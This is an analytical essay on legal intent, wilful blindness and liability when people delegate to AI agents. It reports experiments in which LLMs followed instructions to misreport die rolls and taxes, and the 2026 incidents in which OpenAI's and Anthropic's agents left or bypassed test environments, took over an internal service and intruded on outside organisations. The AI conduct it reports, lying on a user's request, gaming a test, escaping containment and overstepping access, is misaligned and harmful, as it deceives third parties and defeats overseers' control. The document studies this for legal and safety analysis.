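In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls on a screen. For each roll, they earned the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

One group reported the rolls themselves. Everyone else had to use a machine, and the researchers varied how people instructed it.

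| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each result | 95% |
| Through rules | State which number the machine should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Through training data | Choose honest, sometimes inflated or always-six examples for the machine to copy | 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

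A second study, with 801 people, made using the machine optional. About half of those offered the machine used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more users but found no sign that they did, although people took advantage of a vague interface when they had one.

The 15 per cent figure needs some care because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating in part, while a person writing rules had to name a false number to count as cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the two ends of the dial.

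The fall in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent surprised the researchers, because people who write rules have to spell out every lie. Delegating to a machine apparently makes some people less honest even when they have to give it explicit instructions. Honesty fell more when the instructions could be vague.

### Wanting the result without stating the means

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish not to seem dishonest to themselves or others, which is part of why they pass up profitable lies. Someone who types "if the roll is 1, report 6" cannot avoid noticing the lie, but turning a dial towards profit only tells the machine that they would like more money and leaves it to work out the lies.

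This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not observe it directly. They asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

The people who used the dial probably weren't ignorant of anything important, either. The rolls were fixed, so only false reports could raise the payment. Anyone who understood the task and chose "maximize profit" was asking for false reports, and on Bratman's account those reports were a means to the money. The experiment shows that people will use a goal to request a lie they would not spell out. But an operator who tells an agent to raise a company's profits isn't necessarily asking it to lie, because a company can also make money honestly.

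Participants had very little at stake. Reporting ten sixes earned them only 25 cents more than honesty did, and nobody risked a lawsuit or prison. The die-roll task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, but larger stakes would change both the temptation to cheat and the fear of getting caught, and it is hard to say which would matter more. The researchers also did not try to measure legal responsibility. A court has to decide what one operator expected, and it cannot learn that from an average across 150 strangers.

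### Ordinary prompts and obedient machines

Most operators instruct an AI agent in words. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants said that about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with written rules and far less than with the dial. The study found no evidence that people asked GPT-4 to cheat more than they asked the human.

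So a text box alone does not have the dial's effect, although people can still choose to be vague in it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", with a smiley. Independent raters who read only the instructions thought 40 per cent of them asked for cheating. Some of the difference between that figure and the writers' own may come from hints that the writers did not admit to, though GPT-4's classification of the same texts came close to the writers' figure.

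Hinting at what you want makes your intention harder to prove but does not change it. If the participant with the smiley hoped for false reports and would have been disappointed by honest ones, he had the same kind of intention as Ana, who was counting on her agent to lie.

The researchers then gave the instructions to agents. The 975 human agents could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the instruction-writer wanted, so refusing to lie cost them money. A fourth study repeated the exercise with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. The machines carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. Besides GPT-4, the researchers used GPT-4o,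 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. The machines remained more obedient than the humans when each group received instructions meant for the other.

An employer who wants someone to lie has to find an employee willing to do it, and many will refuse. An operator whose agent nearly always obeys has less reason to doubt that it will lie when told to. That makes it easier to show that an operator who gave a dishonest instruction foresaw the result.

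The tax study was also the only one in which people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human to. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and the human 85 per cent. Köbis and colleagues point out that a difference of two percentage points would matter to a tax authority, but it is small compared with the effect of the dial.

Safeguards made the models less likely to obey instructions to cheat, but usually did not stop them entirely. The researchers tried a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting in this task is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that users do not normally see, or at the end of the user's own instruction. The ban at the end of the user's instruction worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, GPT-4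 mostly refused to cheat after any of the messages, while the three newer models mostly kept cheating unless they received the ban in that position.

This safeguard is awkward to rely on because somebody has to predict the particular form of cheating and write a ban on it. An operator who wants the agent to cheat won't write one, so the developer would have to add it automatically for every task where there is something to gain by cheating.

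All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and no replication with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the obedience rates may not describe current agents. The results for the dial and the written rules are less likely to be out of date, because those machines were simple algorithms and the finding is about people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, calls for more research on how to control agents to which people delegate. *Trilemma* (2026) studies a related problem. Its agents represent different users who want the same assignment, and it measures whether the agents deceive, reveal personal information or get the job done. Such a study cannot show what an operator hoped for when writing a vague prompt.

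In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who delegated to artificial agents could become more cooperative, so delegation does not always make people behave worse. But the same paper describes an older experiment in which people chose someone to give money away for them and tended to pick whoever would give least. Köbis and colleagues found something similar when they let people choose agents by their past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were readier to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An operator can therefore ask for cheating by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty, without writing anything incriminating.

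### People who prefer not to look

A vague prompt lets an operator set a goal without saying how the agent should reach it. The operator can also avoid finding out afterwards what the agent did. Economists were studying this kind of chosen ignorance long before AI agents existed.

*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* describes an experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When they could see both payments, 26 per cent made the selfish choice. In another version, they saw only their own payment but could reveal the stranger's. Only 56 per cent revealed it, and 63 per cent of participants chose the option that paid them more.

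*Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* found the same effect. About two-thirds of participants declined to find out how their choice affected their partner, even though they could do so with one free click. Selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points when participants did not know their partner's politics. However, *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* did not find the effect when participants could take bribes.

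People also avoid information when they have nothing to gain from ignorance. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, published in July 2026, about 23 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity. But 20 per cent did so when their own money was not at stake and they had to choose between fairness and efficiency, and 13 per cent did so when there was no trade-off. Some may have wanted to avoid a difficult decision or not cared enough to click. An operator who never opens an agent's activity log may be just as incurious, so the unread log is weak evidence of a guilty motive.

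### Wilful blindness in American and English law

In law, wilful blindness requires something more definite than a preference for not looking. The US Supreme Court set out its elements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep-fat fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer had no American patent markings because SEB had made it for sale in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for American patents but did not mention the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported no infringement, and Pentalpha supplied its fryers to companies that sold them in the United States.

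SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing those companies to infringe the patent. The Court held that this requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent, and there was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of SEB's patent before it heard about an earlier lawsuit. By eight votes to one, the Court decided that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if they

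1. subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha met both conditions. *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (Arner, 2011) explains that the Court saw its silence towards its lawyer as an attempt to create plausible deniability.

The appeals court had accepted a looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected it because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. The Court considered such a person reckless at most. It borrowed its stricter test from criminal cases, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling appears to apply to federal crimes that require knowledge.

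English criminal courts have a similar rule. In *Regina v Griffiths* (1974), the Court of Appeal approved telling jurors that if a defendant deliberately closed his eyes to the circumstances, they may find that he knew or believed the goods were stolen. The more detailed English test comes from a marine insurance case, *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* (2001). Lord Scott recalled how Admiral Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal he knew was there. Lord Clyde required "a conscious reason for blinding the eye", as quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Wilful blindness*.

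The *Dispute resolution case law update* (2019) divides the English civil test into two stages. The person must have a firmly grounded suspicion, not mere speculation, and must consciously decide not to take any step to confirm it. Carelessly failing to investigate is not enough. The wording of this test covers pure inaction more clearly than that of the American test, which requires "deliberate actions". The difference may be smaller in practice, since the most damaging thing Pentalpha did was to say nothing to its lawyer.

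### Whether chosen ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Punishing someone as if they knew something they did not know needs a justification. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, describes a car company's chief executive who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. Advisers offer to investigate. The chief executive refuses, spends the money on a new headquarters and tells them never to raise the matter again. If ignorance were a defence here, people could profit from crime and escape punishment by arranging not to be told.

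The usual justification is that the chief executive is as culpable as someone who knew. Sarch formulates this claim by comparing two people who commit the same act and are alike in every respect, except that one knows the incriminating fact while the other suspects it and deliberately fails to take reasonable steps to find out. The claim is that the second is at least as culpable as the first. Sarch insists on matched pairs because some people who commit crimes knowingly are not very culpable, such as a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud. If being as culpable as the secretary were enough, a slightly careless accountant could count as knowing about a client's fraud.

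Sarch does not think the claim is always true, even with matched pairs. Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) rejects the broad version that many courts use and defends a narrower one. In *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, Ferzan describes the argument as adding two kinds of culpability together. The chief executive breaches a duty to find out and then recklessly carries on. Either alone might be less serious than knowledge, but Sarch argues that the two together can equal it.

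On this view, the *Model Penal Code* is wrong to treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A courier who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of drugs in a suitcase, and has no way to check, would count as knowing even though he did not avoid finding out. A courier who puts the chance at 30 or 40 per cent and refuses to look inside would not count as knowing, although he chose to stay ignorant.

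Critics object to both the law and the moral claim. Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, wrote that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. Husak and Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* treats the dispute as a test of the principle of legality, which forbids punishment without law. If a statute uses the word "knowingly", a court that convicts someone who did not know has arguably changed the offence.

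The moral objection is that a person who knows has faced the decision and chosen to do wrong, while an ignorant person has avoided it and might have stopped if they had known. Child (2021) argues in *Knowledge by any other name* that hiding from a hard decision is a different kind of wrong from making it, even where the two deserve similar punishment. Child also worries that the doctrine could spread too far, so that a man who sets fire to a building and suspects that someone may be inside could count as knowing it unless he has checked every room. The problem is greater in England, where the gap between recklessness and knowledge is wider than under the *Model Penal Code*.

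How culpable a wilfully ignorant person is depends largely on what they would have done with the information. A chief executive who avoids reading a report of fraud, but would have stopped the fraud after reading it, is less culpable than one who reads it and carries on. One who would have carried on anyway gained only an excuse by not reading it, and it is hard to see why that should count in their favour. Courts can rarely be sure which kind of ignorant executive they are judging. Child would prefer legislatures to write new offences, or to name wilful ignorance as an alternative to knowledge in existing ones. That seems better than pretending that the chief executive knew, because the law would then punish them for what they did.

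Sarch and Child agree that chosen ignorance should not substitute for purpose. A person who suspects a result and avoids confirming it is not necessarily aiming at it. Suspicion is also not enough for oblique intention, which requires foreseeing the result as virtually certain.

### "Do whatever it takes", with the log off

Suppose Eva runs a small hotel and tells an agent, "Get our rating up to 4.8 by Friday. Do whatever it takes." She then turns off the activity log, which would have shown her each step. The agent posts forty invented reviews. Suppose also that knowingly publishing false reviews is a crime where she lives.

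Her prompt proves little by itself. People tell colleagues to "do whatever it takes" without meaning that they should break the law, and a hotel can improve its rating honestly. But it can hardly do so by Friday, so the deadline is better evidence of what she expected than the phrase is.

A prosecutor using the *Global-Tech* test would first have to show that Eva believed it highly probable that the agent was posting fake reviews. The evidence would be strong if the agent had posted them for her before, or had suggested doing so in a plan she read. If she had only heard that AI agents sometimes cheat, the prosecutor would probably fail to prove this part of the test, and an English civil court might call her suspicion speculative. The obedience rates that Köbis and colleagues measured would not help the prosecutor much unless Eva had read about them.

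Turning off the log is a deliberate action, but her reason for it matters. She might have wanted to protect guests' personal details or save on storage. Sarch notes that most American courts require that the defendant acted in order to stay ignorant, while for some it is enough that the defendant knew they would. If the log was already off when she bought the agent and she left it off, the American test is harder to meet. The English civil test could still cover her if she had a well-founded suspicion and consciously decided not to check.

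A token check would not necessarily excuse Eva. Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* recounts the case of Charles Jewell, who agreed to drive a stranger's car from Mexico into the United States. Jewell suspected something was wrong, looked the car over briefly and reasoned that if he found nothing, the authorities wouldn't either. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana, and his case became a standard example of wilful blindness. If Eva had read the first page of the log and stopped when the entries turned to reviews, she would be in much the same position.

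The timing also matters, as it did when Carla muted her inbox. When Eva turned off the log, the agent had not yet posted anything. The case against her became stronger on Wednesday, when the rating jumped overnight, she guessed why, and she left the agent running with the log off.

If she does this with one agent after another, a proposal in Sarch's *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017) may also apply to her. Sarch proposes that repeatedly and recklessly letting oneself stay ignorant should sometimes count as knowledge too. He has in mind lawyers and accountants who benefit from not noticing their clients' frauds, but the proposal would also fit a business that keeps deploying agents without any way to see what they do. Courts have not generally adopted it, and Child doubts that separate failures to check can be counted reliably.

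If the offence required only recklessness, a prosecutor would need none of this, because Eva's suspicion could be enough if the risk was unjustified. In a negligence claim, turning off the log might itself be the careless act. Turning it off may also hide little, because the developer's servers may still hold Eva's prompt and the change to her settings, both with timestamps. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

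## The Hugging Face incident: warnings received before the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both developer and operator, because it had built the models and was running them itself. Unlike Eva, who switched off the log that would have shown her what her agent was doing, OpenAI left its monitoring on, and its staff received several warnings before the attack.

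Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the break-in. The agents were trying to get the answers to their own test, and OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Stealing the answers also defeats the purpose of a test, because a model that copies them has not shown that it can work them out. So direct intention does not apply, and oblique intention would require someone at the company to have thought a break-in virtually certain. The remaining possibility is recklessness, which depends on what particular people knew and when.

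### What the staff knew, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds some detail about who knew what in early July. The following sequence is drawn from both.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, which it was not supposed to do, and sees agents getting onto the internet without permission |
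| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline and begin two days of fixes |
| 7 July | The company resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents get onto the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI appears to notice |
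| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | Investigators connect the agents to the attack. OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident to the public |

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification deserves some weight. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge a city's decision about a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who did not know what would happen thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those told that a flood had occurred called the city negligent for not taking it. Readers of the table know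 what the agents did on 11 July, which the on-call staff did not know on 27 June.

The table is also based on the company's own account. Internal messages might show that someone saw the danger clearly, or that nobody considered it.

### Recklessness, date by date

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The English test, from the case of the two boys and the wheelie bin, is shorter but has much the same content.

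Both tests require a risk of a particular kind of harm. To be reckless about the harm to Hugging Face, someone had to see a risk that these agents would get into outsiders' computers, though not necessarily Hugging Face's. OpenAI's staff certainly knew that models cheat, which the company describes as a problem AI systems have had for years, but a general awareness that agents misbehave is not enough.

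In late May, the internal team learned that a barrier had failed. It had not yet learned of any danger to outsiders, because most of what an agent might do on the internet, such as looking up an answer on a public page, harms nobody. A team member who did nothing could be reckless only if they had thought something like "they could attack someone this way", rather than just "they're cheating again".

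The alert of 27 June looks worse because the staff had a decision to make. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the alert concerned suspicious activity by agents moving through the network. The responders considered stopping the run and advised against it, which is good evidence that they thought about some risk. But the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own network, so they may have weighed only the danger to the company's own machines, which the company is free to accept. Their decision would be much harder to defend if they had also heard about the internet access in May.

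A prosecutor's strongest argument would probably concern OpenAI's decision on 7 July to restart the same kind of evaluation, with some safeguards off so that it could measure the models' full ability. Two days earlier, responders had found agents in control of a service that was supposed to limit them, so the company knew that its agents could defeat a security control and would do so without being told to. A prosecutor would argue that fixing one flaw gives little assurance against others when the models' whole task is to find flaws. OpenAI could answer that it had closed the routes it knew about, and that the agents later got out through a different, previously unknown flaw.

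The risk must also be unjustified. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is valuable because releasing it untested would put everyone else's security at risk. But that doesn't explain why the tests had to resume within two days. A delay would have slowed the research, but OpenAI accepted that after 20 July, when it blocked the evaluation altogether. On the published facts, the restart looks like a serious misjudgement of a known kind of danger. Whether it was reckless depends on whether anyone who approved it thought the agents might get out again and harm outsiders.

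The staff are less open to criticism for the days that followed. If they did not know the break-in was happening, they were not choosing to let it continue, whereas Dan was choosing to let his agent continue once he had read three of its emails. Hugging Face said on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, and someone at OpenAI might have wondered whose it was. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, which would be odd for a company trying not to find out, so it is hard to call it wilfully blind.

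### Whether precautions defeat the charge

OpenAI ran its tests in an isolated environment, and commentators disagree about what that proves. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* treats it as evidence of "an affirmative intent to keep the model contained", and compares switching off the safeguards to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. But in *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers who advise companies on such cases, think a prosecutor could plausibly allege recklessness against a company that deliberately disables safeguards, has a highly capable model exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to outside networks.

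A precaution lowers the risk, which makes the remaining risk easier to justify. It is also evidence that somebody saw the risk, since people don't build a sealed environment for a program they believe is harmless. An English case from 1986 shows both effects. A martial arts student named Shimmen, showing off to friends, aimed a kick at a shop window, intending to stop just short of it, but broke the glass. He explained that he had weighed up the odds and left a margin of a couple of inches. The High Court held that he was reckless because he knew some risk remained and took it anyway.

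Under the present English rule, Shimmen would have a defence if he had honestly believed that there was no risk at all, however silly the belief. OpenAI's position likewise depends on whether the people who approved the restart believed that their fixes had removed the risk of another escape or only reduced it. If they believed they had only reduced it, the precautions alone don't defeat the charge, and the question becomes whether the tests were worth the remaining risk. OpenAI would have a much better answer to that than Shimmen, because his kick had no value to weigh against the risk.

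Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to remove a safeguard, along with the reasons and the names of those who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence. The record can also hurt the company, since a memo that lists "the agents may find another way out" and then approves the test proves that its author knew of the risk. Companies should still write the memo, because it gives a court their reasons to weigh, and a company that stops writing things down to avoid creating evidence is moving towards wilful blindness.

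### Whether a company knows what its teams know

The internal team saw the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a way of communicating, or did not grasp its significance. Each group had only some of the relevant information, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge the company would want to combine what the two groups knew.

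Adding together what different employees knew is often unnecessary, because it matters only if every individual was innocent. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. So if one manager who approved the restart was reckless, that manager's state of mind can be enough.

American courts disagree about whether a company can be held to know what its employees know only collectively. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. The appeal court approved, reasoning that a company should not escape liability because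 it divides work, and therefore knowledge, among its employees. In 2010 another appeal court refused to apply that approach in a civil fraud case against a government contractor, because it allowed a company to be found to have guilty knowledge even if none of its employees had such knowledge.

The bank case is easier to accept than an equivalent case against OpenAI would be. One employee can know how much a customer withdrew while another knows the reporting rule, and together those two facts are all the bank needed to know. Foresight, however, is a conclusion that someone draws from facts. One team may know that the agents can reach the internet, and another that they can take over a server, without anyone having thought that the agents might take over somebody else's server. Adding up the teams' knowledge shows what the company *could* have foreseen if they had talked to each other, which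 is foreseeability and belongs in a negligence claim.

This would reward companies for poor communication if they could keep their teams apart so that no warning ever reached a person with the power to act. But a court could treat that arrangement as deliberate ignorance, like that of Sarch's chief executive, who told the advisers never to raise the emissions tests again. The court in the bank case took a step in that direction by letting the jury find wilfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone there wanted to keep the leaders uninformed, and ordinary disorganisation is enough to explain why they were.

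English law makes prosecution harder still. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a company has a guilty state of mind only if someone who acts as its "directing mind" has one. The manager of one supermarket was too junior, so his failings did not count as the company's own. Parliament has since extended the rule to senior managers, at least for economic crimes. On-call staff who answer an alert would not normally qualify under either version.

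### The mental elements of the American hacking statute

Even a plainly reckless company has committed a crime only if recklessness is enough for the offence. The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The version published by govinfo, the government's publishing service, contains four offences that could apply to the incident.

| Provision | Mental state for the conduct | Mental state for the result | Usual maximum for a first offence |
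|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it | None stated for obtaining information | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program or command | Intentionally causing damage | 10 years if certain harms follow |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Recklessly causing damage | 5 years if certain harms follow |
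| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | None stated for causing damage and loss | 1 year |

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and a corporation can be a defendant.

Cohen and colleagues build their theory on (a)(5)(B) because it contains the word "recklessly". But that word applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must first show that the defendant *intentionally* accessed the computer. OpenAI may have taken a risk that its agents would enter outsiders' systems, but that is not the same as intending them to. Provision (a)(2) also requires intentional access, though it otherwise fits the facts well because the agents obtained information. The remaining provision, (a)(5)(A), does not mention access but requires an intention to cause damage.

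A prosecutor might reply that the agents meant to get in. Above the Law borrows this idea from Gervais and Nay, who argue that lawyers should identify intent by how a system functions, not by whether it has a mind. Even if that is right, the agents can't be defendants, and OpenAI intended them to stay where they were. To convict the company, the court would have to combine the agents' purpose with the company's legal personality, creating an offender that did not exist before. Innocent agency does not help the prosecutor either. It applied to Catherine Michael because she wanted the baby dead, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted access to Hugging Face.

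Congress chose this requirement deliberately in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in part of the Act to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The legislators were thinking of someone who stumbles into another person's files, not someone who launches a program that may search for such files.

British law appears to have a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the defendant knows that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

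A victim can also sue under the American Act within two years, but only if the defendant violated it, so the Act's mental elements apply in civil cases too. The Act also does not allow claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

### The Morris worm

Shortly after the incident, the security expert Bruce Schneier wondered why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

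In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor network security was. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant it to spread widely without disturbing anyone, so he designed it to limit how often it copied itself onto a machine that already had it. But he miscalculated, and the copies multiplied far faster than he expected, crashing computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. When he saw this, he and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

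A jury convicted Morris under the Act as it then stood, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. He appealed, arguing that he had never intended to cause any loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit had to decide whether "intentionally" applied only to the access or also to the loss. The judges did not think the grammar settled the question, so they compared the wording with the 1984 version. Congress had put a mental state requirement before both the access and the damage in 1984, but only before the access in 1986. The court concluded that the prosecution had to prove intentional access but not intentional damage, and upheld the conviction. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

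Congress has since rewritten the provision, but the current (a)(5)(C) still requires intentional access and specifies no mental state for the resulting damage.

It did not help Morris that he gave his program no further directions after releasing it, had built in a precaution, and tried to put things right. Under the ruling, an operator who tells an AI agent to get into a rival's server and look around can be guilty if the agent wipes a database while it is there, even though he never wanted or expected the damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a car maker sent out a software update that unintentionally damaged a customer's vehicle. The judge allowed the claim to proceed because the company had meant the update to reach the car.

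For OpenAI, the analogy fails on the point that mattered most in the appeal. Morris designed his worm to enter machines where he had no account, and he released it deliberately, from a computer at another university so that nobody would trace it to him. He planned the access, and only the damage was accidental. OpenAI's agents, however, entered Hugging Face against the company's plan. Under *Morris*, a prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant intended the damage, but must still prove that the defendant intended the access.

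OpenAI had more reason than Morris to foresee harm. Morris had one chance to get his numbers right and learned of his mistake only after the release. OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings, during which its staff saw agents defeat controls. Someone who judges the two by how much danger they had reason to see might well think worse of OpenAI, although it was Morris who committed an offence. That is a defect in a statute that treats intentional trespass as the central wrong, because when agents choose their own targets, the greater wrong may be letting them run after the warnings.

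No court appears to have decided how to find intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion on its own. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* mentions a related ruling from 5 August 2026. An appeal court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim under the Act against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had entered private Amazon customer accounts. Those agents were working for the customers, so the ruling is little help in cases where nobody directed the agent to enter a system.

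### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the access.

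Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, so the models got online without breaking out of anything. Their instructions had told them that they had no internet access. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models came across real systems and took them for part of the exercise. A human tester who honestly made the same mistake would not have been trespassing intentionally.

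Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, three months before the review. Recklessness depends on whether anyone knew about the connection at the time. If the staff believed that the tests were offline, they were not consciously disregarding the risk that a model would attack a real company, and their failure to check the settings raises a question of negligence. OpenAI's staff knew before July that some of their barriers had failed. A charge of recklessness would therefore be harder to bring against Anthropic than against OpenAI, even though Anthropic's security may have been weaker, since there was no barrier for an agent to get past.

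That applies only to incidents before the company learned of the problem. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found signs of internet access and suspended all its hacking evaluations that same day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. If Anthropic had kept the tests running over those four days, its position would have been closer to OpenAI's on 7 July. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed real-world hacking by its models during tests. No developer can now plausibly claim to be unaware of this possibility, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the people running a particular test believed about that test.

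### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Prosecution seemed to have political support, because an executive order of June 2026 had directed the US Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who use AI to break into computers. OpenAI does not appear to have been criminally charged by early December 2026, perhaps partly because the Act requires intentional access.

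In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded that OpenAI release the full record of what the agents had done and pay $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He did not make these demands in a lawsuit, and the two companies do not appear to have announced a settlement.

*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding information and asserted that its actions "may have violated state and federal laws", including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama announced an investigation on 24 August and sent a subpoena. California opened its own investigation in September and also issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena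 amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A lawsuit covered by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, making two claims described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, broadly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights, by testing advanced models without adequate containment and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has reported.

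According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that the company privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly reporting 27 incidents. These incidents could have warned staff about what happened in July only if they noticed them beforehand, rather than in a later review.

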